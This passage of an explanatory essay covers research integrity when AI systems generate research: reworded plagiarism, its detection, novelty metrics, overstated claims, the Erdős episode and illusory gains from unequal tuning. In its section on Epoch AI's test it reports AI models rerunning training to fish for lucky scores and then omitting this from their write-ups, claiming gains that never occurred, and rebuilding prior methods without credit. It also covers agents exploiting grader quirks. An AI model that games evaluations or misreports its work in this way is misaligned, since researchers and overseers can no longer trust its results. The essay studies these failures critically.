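| 5 | Calibrate the score against how often answers are correct | Map the score to a "calibrated uncertainty estimate" |

In the simplest version by Lin and colleagues, there are m answers, and w_ij is the similarity of answers i and j on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree of answer i is the sum of its similarities to all the answers, itself included:

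d_i = w_i1 + w_i2 + … + w_im

The uncertainty is then

U = 1 − (d_1 + … + d_m) / m²

Suppose a model answers a question about Zeus's city with "Olympia", "Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". If the two Olympias have a similarity of 0.9 and Corinth has a similarity of 0.1 to each, the degrees are 2.0, 2.0 and 1.2, and U is about 0.42. If all three answers meant the same thing, U would be 0. The AI proposal's own example is about how far a train goes in 2.5 hours at 60 miles per hour. All three attempts give 150 miles, so the network is fully connected, the resonance score is 0.95 and the uncertainty is 0.05.

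The two methods differ in some ways. The proposal has the language model itself compare the attempts, while Lin and colleagues mainly used a small separate classifier. The proposal also suggests measuring centrality with PageRank, the algorithm Google built its search engine on, and plans tests on mathematics and logic problems. Those tests might have produced a small advance if the authors had known they were extending an existing method, but the proposal presents the whole method as new.

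Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. Si and colleagues' three reviewers hadn't noticed it, and each gave the proposal 6 out of 10 for novelty, which meant "reasonably novel" and probably enough for a paper. One of them had looked for earlier work, hadn't found the same idea, and singled out the network of attempts as the part they had never seen. Lin and colleagues had described it online more than a year before the reviewers' cut-off date.

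Gupta and Pruthi's other detailed case is less clear-cut. The AI Scientist's paper "DualDiff" combines two diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. It weighs the two against each other with the same mechanism as an earlier paper, whose authors confirmed a score of 5. But one of DualDiff's training objectives is only "closely analogous" to theirs, and its use of two resolutions resembles someone else's work. On the scale above, DualDiff falls between a renamed method and a recombination.

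### Why software misses a reworded idea

Rewording used to be much cruder. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov reported that published papers contained "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "colossal information" for "big data". The phrases probably came from software that swaps words for synonyms so that plagiarism checkers find no match. Anyone who knew the field could see that something was wrong, and a program can search for known examples. *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (2025) proposes software to detect the phrases and restore the originals. Language models have mostly removed this clue, because the terms they substitute, such as "resonance graph", sound like real technical terms.

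Plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin look for runs of words that a document shares with earlier ones. "Weighted adjacency matrix" and "resonance graph" describe the same network but have no word in common, so the checker finds no match. Making the checker more sensitive doesn't help much, because it would start to flag stock phrases like "we evaluate our method on three datasets" and still miss the renamed network.

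Gupta and Pruthi tested whether language models can detect reworded work. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals by changing the terminology, keywords and motivation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do this. When a model was given both the disguised proposal and the original, it recognised the plagiarism 89% of the time. When it had to find the original using Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, the rate fell to 51% for Claude and 68.5% for GPT-4o. Without the original or a search engine, Claude detected 1.3% and GPT-4o 32.7%, though GPT-4o probably had an advantage because it had written the disguises.

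Gupta and Pruthi also tried Turnitin and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning as well as by keyword, on 36 of the proposals. Neither tool caught any of them. On the real matches that source authors had confirmed, OpenScholar listed the right paper once and Turnitin never did.

Finding the source is therefore the hard part, since comparing two papers is fairly easy once you have both. But these figures don't measure false alarms. Every proposal in the test was reworded from existing work, so a program that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%.

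A more recent competition had better results. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models merge two to four real papers into a fake one, and asked teams to find the sources among 100,000 papers. A standard keyword search, which gives extra weight to rare words, placed 58% of the sources in its top ten results. The winning team reached 85% by searching for one sentence at a time and combining keyword search with search by meaning.

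Greiner-Petter and colleagues think keyword search did well because technical terms often survive paraphrasing. They asked the models to paraphrase but not to replace the terminology, and they favoured fakes that still contained traceable clues. Keyword search therefore probably works well against a plagiarist who only asks for a paraphrase, but anyone can ask a model to change the terms as well.

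Numbers may also help trace reworded work to its source. One of GPT-4o's disguised versions kept the original paper's claims of an 85% saving in computing resources and a single day of training. But searching by numbers alone found only 17% of the sources in the competition.

### Distance as a novelty score

Some researchers measure novelty with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, which one can picture as a point in space, and it learns to put texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. A simple novelty score for a new paper x, compared with earlier papers y₁ to yₙ, is

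novelty(x) = 1 − the highest cosine similarity between x and any yᵢ

This copes with paraphrase better than text matching does, because it doesn't need any words in common. It still fails in several ways.

If authors describe an old statistical method in the language of quantum physics, the new text's embedding may be close to those of physics papers and far from that of the original. A similarity cutoff can also miss ideas that are nearly the same. Si and colleagues treated two generated ideas as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both have a model hold several answers at once and work out its uncertainty from them, but their similarity was 0.77, so they counted as different ideas.

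The score can also make a valuable paper look redundant. "Waiting for hints improved test scores" and "waiting for hints did not improve test scores" would probably have very similar embeddings. If the second finding comes from a large, careful replication, it may be the more important one.

Some ideas are far from every existing paper because they are bad. A plan to predict earthquakes from the rhymes in local poetry, for example, would score as highly novel. The score also depends on which papers are in the database, so an old idea looks new if the original paper is missing. A large distance is therefore weak evidence of novelty, though the neighbouring paper is well worth reading when the distance is small.

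### Do newer systems copy less?

*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) is a reply to Gupta and Pruthi. Saraogi and colleagues suspect that copying is mainly a problem with simple prompting, and that systems that work in many steps can move beyond familiar ideas. They compared five systems, including one that repeatedly criticises and revises its own draft, one that breaks a question into smaller ones, and Google's Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents debate a plan.

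Six experts each rated five anonymous proposals. Co-Scientist and a system based on Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, GPT Deep Research averaged 3.83, and the self-criticising system averaged 2.17. Each average comes from six ratings, so one expert scoring a point lower would have reduced it by 0.17. The scores by field suggest that most proposals had only one rater.

The main problem is that Saraogi and colleagues didn't check for plagiarism, as they acknowledge. They argue that high novelty scores are still evidence against copying, but three reviewers called the resonance proposal reasonably novel when its method had already been published. Newer systems may well copy less, but testing that would require repeating Gupta and Pruthi's search, preferably with human proposals mixed in.

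### The ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

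*Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing". The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

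The searches were useful, as Bloom said then. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains why people had missed the papers. A 1984 paper settled one problem with a more general theorem, in different vocabulary, and never mentioned Erdős. Erdős and two colleagues had posed another problem in 1958. Its solution was in a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Honest mathematicians had used different words for the same thing, much as the resonance proposal did, and GPT-5 recognized it anyway. Weil could truthfully have announced that GPT-5 could find forgotten solutions, and that would have been impressive.

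AI has since solved major open problems. In January 2026, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) described the first Erdős problem that an AI system had solved on its own with no known earlier solution. A forum user known for finding earlier solutions to problems supposedly solved by AI looked for one and found none. An OpenAI model later disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects 110 solved research problems, and for 55 of them the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics.

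### Honest rediscovery

People keep finding earlier solutions to problems that AI seemed to have solved first. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives figures from a public register of AI work on Erdős problems. The register lists 57 results that AI produced without significant human help and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. It lists another 24 for which somebody later found such work. About three in ten of these apparent firsts had a precedent, and that share can only rise as people find more old papers.

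Rewording existing results as new work doesn't require dishonesty. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how many checks are needed in a certain kind of error-detecting code that involves networks with n points. A simple argument shows that about n checks are enough, and they asked GPT-5 whether fewer would do. After several faulty arguments, it gave an elegant proof that at least n/2 checks (rounded down) are necessary. They then found, without AI, a construction that needs exactly that many.

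They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was exactly Alon's, but GPT-5 hadn't mentioned him. When they gave GPT-5 Pro the question in a new conversation and asked whether it knew anything about the problem, it named Alon's paper.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) calls this "automated plagiarism", a failure to credit sources that comes from how the model generates text, whatever the researcher intended. Its case for doubting that models make discoveries looks much weaker after the results of 2026, but a model that can prove new theorems can still repeat an old one without naming its source.

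An honest rediscovery adds as little as a deliberate copy for readers who already know the original. It can still serve as a check, because two mathematicians who reach the same theorem independently are less likely to have both made a mistake. The check doesn't work if one of the proofs comes from a language model that may have trained on the other.

A rediscovery may also contain something new. Guruswami and Gopalan's construction differed from Alon's, so it was still a second proof of half the result. They could say so only because they had found Alon's paper. When an AI search finds no existing solution to a problem, Bloom, Terence Tao and others now post that on the Erdős website, so that anyone working on the problem knows somebody has looked.

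## Overstated novelty and importance

A result can be new and correct but much smaller than its authors make it look. Suppose a team has a language model read patients' records at a rural eye clinic and predict who will miss their next appointment, so that the clinic can phone those people. The team tests four ways of choosing whom to phone, each of which may pick the same number of patients:

| Method | Caught, out of 1,000 missed appointments |
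|---|---|
| A 2008 formula based on age and distance from the clinic | 610 |
| Phoning the patients who have missed the most appointments before | 790 |
| The best published method | 830 |
| The team's language model | 840 |

The language model beats the best published method by only ten appointments in a thousand, which could easily be luck. The authors can still make this look like a breakthrough without writing anything false.

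They can start by comparing the model only with a weak rival, the 2008 formula, and reporting that the model catches 38% more missed appointments. The figure is correct, but it doesn't help clinics choose a method, because none was considering going back to that formula.

They can also leave out the baseline, the simple method that a new one has to beat to be useful. Here the baseline is phoning the patients with the most absences, whom a receptionist could find with a spreadsheet. Without that comparison, readers will credit the language model with all 840 catches. Adding the best published method wouldn't fix this, because readers still couldn't tell how little either method improves on the receptionist's list.

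"The First Language Model to Predict Missed Appointments at Rural Eye Clinics" can be an accurate title even if language models have already been used to predict missed appointments at city eye clinics and at rural dentists. With 20 kinds of clinic, 10 kinds of model, 5 kinds of patient record and 2 kinds of location, there are 2,000 combinations, and a paper can claim to be the first on any that hasn't been tried. A qualifier like "rural" matters only if it changes what readers should expect. The first trial of a drug in pregnant women is important because doctors can't assume that results from other patients apply during pregnancy. There would need to be a similar reason to think that rural eye patients are different.

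Finally, the team can describe the model as "a novel, robust framework with the potential to transform patient care". "Robust" suggests that they tested it in conditions that might have broken it, but they tested it at only one clinic. The word "potential" makes the claim about patient care hard to disprove, but they never checked whether phoning these patients made them more likely to turn up.

### AI ideas before and after the experiment

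Untested ideas are even easier to overrate, because there are no results to compare with anything. This is a problem for the best-known evidence that AI has original ideas, a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. Some of the proposals that Gupta and Pruthi later matched with earlier work came from this study.

In that study, 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with getting computers to handle human language, each wrote one research idea. Seventy-nine researchers rated ideas without knowing where they came from. Some people did both, so 104 took part. According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, the raters saw 49 human ideas, 49 that an AI system had generated and selected, and 49 AI ideas that a person had selected. The organisers had already made the writing style consistent. The AI's ideas scored higher for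 novelty than the human ones, and there was no significant difference in feasibility. Zhang and colleagues point out that the AI system could generate many ideas and submit the best, while each person submitted only one.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had people carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 experienced researchers, on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got one from the AI system, which was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing which ideas came from the AI system.

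Average scores, out of 10, changed like this:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once people had tried the ideas, the AI ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores and lost their lead. They ended up slightly below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

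Less effort on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the result. People did spend less time on them, 94 hours against 113, but reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and thought the papers were about equally faithful to the original ideas. Stricter reviewing the second time can't explain the result either, unless reviewers were stricter only with AI ideas.

The drop in effectiveness makes sense, because the first raters had to guess whether a method would work, while the second group could see the results. The comments suggest that the first raters often gave an idea the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an AI idea would be worthy of acceptance at any conference, *assuming* the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, reviewers complained that one AI method hardly improved on a basic prompt, and that the paper on another compared it only with the simplest baselines.

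The drop in novelty scores is odder, because testing a method doesn't make it less original. The AI ideas still lost a full point, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. Reviewers may have recognised familiar techniques once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have made them less generous overall. Either way, they probably based their first novelty scores partly on the hope that an idea would turn out well, and were too hopeful about the AI ideas.

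Raters' high expectations for the AI ideas came partly from proposed studies that would have been expensive to run. Six of the 24 AI ideas, and none of the human ones, included human evaluations that the people carrying out the ideas replaced with automatic scoring. One rater had thought that an analysis with real native speakers "could be a major contribution". It's easy to propose such an analysis when nobody has to find and pay the speakers yet. But when Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so the replaced evaluations explain only a small part of the gap.

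Zhang and colleagues report a related result from MLRC-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions in which AI agents propose methods and run them. The correlation between a method's novelty rating and its performance was −0.06, which is close to zero. The ratings could still be accurate, because an original method can be useless, but they are a poor guide to whether an idea is worth a hundred hours of somebody's time.

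The findings are limited because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old and all the ideas were about prompting (better ways to word instructions to a language model).

### Two papers that failed with the people who knew the question

More recent systems can run the experiments too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. The AI agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per question, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

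The first question, "Personas", was about the characters that language models can adopt and how to control them. The second, "TabPFN", was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and the goal was a detector for new data that differ from what a model was built to handle.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving Personas 2 out of 6 and TabPFN 1 out of 6. The highest score on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the Personas paper, which got 2 for significance. Their main objections sort roughly as follows:

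| Objection | Paper | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A few failed signals don't show that no signal could work | TabPFN | Error |
| A measure may be circular | Personas | Possible error |
| Unclear why the approach matters, since it did no better than an alternative in a fair comparison | Personas | Lack of substance |
| No original positive contribution beyond earlier papers | TabPFN | Lack of substance |
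| Hand-picked traits and a small training set | Personas | Depends on the claim |
| Dense writing that hides what matters | Both | Neither |

The hand-picked traits show how close the two faults are. Researchers who test five traits they happened to choose and draw conclusions about traits in general are making an error. If they limit the conclusion to those five, it may be true, but few readers will need it.

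The TabPFN paper had the same problem. After the agent's early detectors failed, it argued that nothing inside the model could serve as a signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made the same objection, noting that the agent had tried only six statistics of its own design. Claiming only that those six didn't work would fix the error, but it would also remove most of the reason to read the paper.

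Kirgis and colleagues found that when an AI reviewer attacked the foundations of a paper, both agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could describe the paper as "honest". Caveats can correct an overstated claim, but they can't make up for the lack of a finding. The agents also ran follow-up experiments and extra checks, but neither gave up its failing approach and started again, although each had more than half of its $3,000 left at the end. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, saw the hypotheses get "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

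The agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. In the Personas work, training a model only on the *style* of harmful answers didn't make it behave badly in general. This was potentially surprising, because training on harmful answers themselves can do that. But the agent's own reviewer called what seems to be the same result "close to definitional".

Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the rejections seem fair. Kirgis and colleagues saw most of the same failures when they repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as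 the human ones. The test used models from the middle of 2026, so it doesn't show whether the newest models would do better.

### A claimed improvement and the measured one

Kirgis and colleagues didn't find the agents hiding or misrepresenting experiments to make the papers look better. The research group Epoch AI did find something like this in a test where success meant a higher score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and asked them to invent a training technique that beat a strong baseline. It measured the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

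By a generous estimate, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 claimed an improvement that its technique hadn't produced.

Much of the apparent progress came from repetition. Training includes some randomness, so two runs of the same method get slightly different scores. Both models reran nearly identical training, which gave a useless method more chances to get lucky. Suppose a method makes no difference at all, and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of several runs will then beat the method's true average by about this much:

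| Number of runs | Expected advantage of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |

If a paper compares the best of ten runs of its model with a single run of the baseline, the result will look like a modest discovery even if the model is no better. The extra runs alone are enough to explain a lead like the eye-clinic model's ten extra appointments.

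According to Owen and Bye, transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that some were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from partway through training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements. Sol left them out of its write-up.

The write-ups also exaggerated novelty. Both described their methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye note that this wasn't directly untrue. A fact-checker might have found every step in Fable 5's description of its method accurate, but a reader would still have thought that the method was new and that it worked.

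Newer models probably had SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, gave up, and presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score.

The difference between the two tests may come from what the agents had to deliver. An agent in the first could write up a negative result and still have a paper, whereas an agent in the second had to beat a number, as many human researchers do. But there are only two tests, and they also used different models and instructions.

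### Counting promotional words

Researchers can count the words in far more papers than they could replicate. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) studied successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1985 to 2020. According to Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, the study found that applicants increasingly relied on promotional language and emotional appeals. The applications all predate ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can't have started the trend, and these data can't show whether chatbots sped it up.

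*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) searched the abstracts of 17 million published papers from 2000 to 2024 for 139 "hype" words from the NIH research, including "novel", "robust", "unique" and "promising". The words became steadily more common in all 23 fields over the whole period, and the increase accelerated markedly from 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Business papers used the most hype for most of that time, but computer science papers now use more.

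To see whether AI was involved, Cunningham and colleagues also counted 300 words, such as "delve" and "underscores", that are much more common in AI-generated abstracts than in human ones. In four scientific fields, the quarter of papers with the most AI words had about 30% more hype than the quarter with the fewest.

This is only a correlation, and the two word lists partly measure the same thing. "Groundbreaking" is among the ten strongest AI words and is also highly promotional. Authors who like to exaggerate may also be keener to use AI. Still, given the timing, AI editing probably accounts for some of the acceleration.

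Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) describes a study of 820,000 abstracts that found a similar change. In computer science, adjectives that language models tend to use, such as "seamless" and "distinctive", became about 40% more common within a few months of ChatGPT's release. About two-thirds of the authors came from countries where English isn't the native language. Many of them may have asked a chatbot to correct their English, and it may have added these adjectives without changing the results.

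Word counts also can't separate promotion from description. "Novel" is promotional in "a novel framework" but not in "the novel coronavirus", and "first" may just mean the first of three experiments. More importantly, counting words doesn't show whether the result justifies them. A team that cured a fatal disease could accurately call the result "unprecedented", while the eye-clinic team could write that their model "catches 38% more missed appointments" and score zero for hype.

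Yang and Zhang come closer to testing this, because they compare promotion with a separate measure of novelty. They studied 15,328 papers that *Nature Communications* published with their reviews from 2016 to 2021. Among the most novel papers, those with stronger promotional language got more positive comments about their novelty. Reviewers disagreed more about moderately novel papers when the promotion was stronger, but it made little difference for very novel or very conventional ones. This makes sense if reviewers rely on the authors' description mainly when they can't easily judge the novelty.

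However, all of these papers had been good enough for the journal to accept, so the study can't show whether promotion helps a weak paper get in. The measure of novelty is also indirect. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, Yang and Zhang calculate

z = (observed frequency − frequency expected by chance) / standard deviation

A low z means papers rarely cite the two journals together. A paper's novelty score is the 10th percentile of its z values with the sign reversed, so papers with unusual journal pairs get high scores. The eye-clinic team could get a high score by citing an ophthalmology journal and a linguistics journal, even if their model caught no more missed appointments than the receptionist.

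## Decorative mathematics, speculation and unexplained gains in machine learning papers

Authors can also make a small result look substantial with what they put around it, such as a theory of why the method works, extra components, a theorem or an impressive name. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four habits of this kind, years before language models could write whole papers:

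1. Authors present speculation as explanation.
2. They fail to identify what caused an improvement.
3. They use mathematics that impresses or obscures and doesn't clarify, which is called mathiness.
4. They misuse language, for instance by giving a simple technique a name that suggests human thought.

Lipton and Steinhardt wrote "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" for a debate workshop at ICML and don't claim to give a balanced view of the field. They took several examples from their own papers and most of the others from established researchers, because students would find it harder to reply to criticism. They think a paper with one of the faults they describe can still be good, and they only speculate that the faults were becoming more common.

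### Speculation presented as explanation

Their main example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a neural network during training. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, wrote that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as the earlier layers learn.

Checking this requires a way to measure the change, which Ioffe and Szegedy never specified. Suppose that with batch normalization the average input to a layer moves by 0.1 during training and the spread doubles, while without it the average moves by 1.0 and the spread stays the same. Batch normalization then reduces the shift in the average but increases the shift in the spread. A statement this vague can't be shown to be false, and the improvement it was meant to explain was real. Later authors repeated the explanation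 as "well-known", though other research suggests that it may be wrong.

Steinhardt admits to the same habit. One of Steinhardt's papers stated that data with many dimensions give an attacker more room to fool a model, but reported no experiment that varied the number of dimensions.

Speculation is harmless if readers can recognize it. The inventors of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, compared it at length to sexual reproduction, but only in a section labelled "Motivation". Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or get a system to work.

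### Gains credited to the wrong cause

Many authors change several parts of a method at once and report only the combined improvement. They should also run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part to see how much it contributes. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that a paper with five new components and no ablations can look like more work than a paper with one new component, even though its authors skipped the experiments that would show which components matter.

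Often the improvement comes from tuning, which means trying different settings for the training process. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Suppose a team builds a program that identifies birds from recordings. A standard network scores 84.0% with the settings from its original paper. The team adds an "echo filter", tries 50 combinations of settings, and reaches 86.0%. Their paper reports a two-point gain. Somebody else then gives the standard network the same 50 tries:

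| | Original settings | Best of 50 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| With the filter | 84.1% | 86.0% |

The team compared the top left number with the bottom right one. The gain breaks down as

2.0 points = 1.8 from tuning + 0.2 from the filter

so tuning accounts for 90% of it. Even the remaining 0.2 could be luck. If repeated training runs of the same model give scores with a standard deviation s, and the true difference between two models is Δ, a standard formula for the number of runs needed per model is

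N = 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × s²

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. With Δ = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the team would need about 36 runs of each model.

Every number in the bird paper is correct, and the network with the filter did beat the standard network by two points. But a reader who adds the filter and keeps the old settings will gain only 0.1 points. The useful discovery was that the old settings were bad, and the team may not have mentioned it.

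A careless ablation could have hidden this too. Settings that suit the filter may not suit the network without it. If the team had removed the filter and kept the new settings, the score might have dropped to 85.0%, and the filter would have seemed to add a full point. A fair ablation requires retuning the network after removing the component. That can take a lot of compute, and Lipton and Steinhardt accept that ablations are sometimes impractical and aren't the only way to understand a method.

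Reviewers notice missing ablations. *AblationBench* (2025) collects 5,960 submissions to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, for which reviewers requested specific ablations. In a sample of 50, the authors accepted the suggestions as valid in 41. But reviewers rarely have the time or computing power to retune a baseline themselves.

### Older methods, properly tuned

Between 2017 and 2020, several teams did that retuning for whole research areas. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), the old method was the LSTM, a network design from 1997. The newer rivals were recurrent highway networks and a design that came from an automated search. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank, networks of similar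 size scored as follows:

| Design | Earlier published result | After Melis and colleagues' tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

With tuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable, so its lead was probably not luck. The highway network improved much less, probably because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than the LSTMs they compared it with. On a test of predicting single characters, though, the LSTM and the highway network were about level.

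In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried up to 100 settings for each version and found no evidence that any of them consistently beat an early one. A supposedly worse version could beat a supposedly better one if it was tuned more extensively.

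Although no version won consistently, their scores did differ. On pictures of faces, one newer version scored 30.0 and the early one 55.0, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, the same newer version did worse, scoring 20.3 against 6.8. Some of the newer versions may therefore have been real advances for particular kinds of image.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Many papers in the field reported more than doubling the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned 14 methods equally and found that accuracy had hardly risen between 2006 and 2019. On bird photographs, the 2006 method's top match was correct 68.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a method from 2019. On cars, the newer method did better, with 84.5% compared with 81.8%.

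Some of the low scores for the old method seem to have come from a poor implementation in a 2016 paper, and later authors kept citing them. Such a citation can be accurate. Musgrave and colleagues point out that many of the papers also had theories about why their methods worked so much better, which explained nothing if the gains didn't exist.

Musgrave and colleagues also complained that authors used the test set to choose settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) finds that this raises scores only very slightly on image classification and language tasks, because the same settings tend to score best either way. Unequal tuning is probably the bigger problem.

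### The same problem in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found similar problems in research on language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a large model to a task with little computation by training a small set of extra parameters. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Forty-six used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned all three settings that Lee and colleagues considered most important.

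When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine improved versions of it, the best results of all ten were within 1–2% of each other. The methods' best learning rates differed a lot, by a factor of ten in one case, so comparing them at a single rate favours whichever method suits that rate. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), for example, plain LoRA averaged 55.23 on a set of language tasks at the lowest learning rate and 79.66 at a higher one. Only one variant clearly beat plain LoRA's best score, with 81.37.

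Optimizers are the procedures that adjust a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, during training. Researchers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW twice as fast for a small model. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the best speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models they tested, which had 1.2 billion parameters. Even that gain is worth having when training costs millions of dollars.

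An unexplained gain can also come from the test. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that improve AI agents by repeatedly rewriting their instructions and keeping the versions that score higher. They looked for the one rule in the final instructions that seemed most responsible for the improvement and added only that rule to the original agent. Across 27 cases with reported gains above three points, adding that one sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

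These sentences mostly exploited quirks of the tests, such as a grader that accepted answers in only one format. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The agents had scored higher on the original tests, but most of the improvement came from fitting those tests.

Zeng and colleagues also looked at 171 results from nine papers in this area. The new method's median lead over the strongest competing method was 3.4 points, and none of the results included an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. By the formula above, confirming a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, would take about 23 runs per method.

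These re-evaluations show that papers in a field can report steady gains for years while the methods hardly improve. But researchers usually choose areas where they suspect a problem, so the results don't mean that most progress in machine learning is illusory.

### Where the word "mathiness" comes from

Romer (2015) introduced the word "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* to criticize fellow economists. In a good mathematical theory, the words, symbols and data are closely connected. Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth, for example, has a variable called "capital", which stands for observable things like machines and buildings. Mathiness also mixes words and symbols, but connects them so loosely that authors can slip from one meaning to another.

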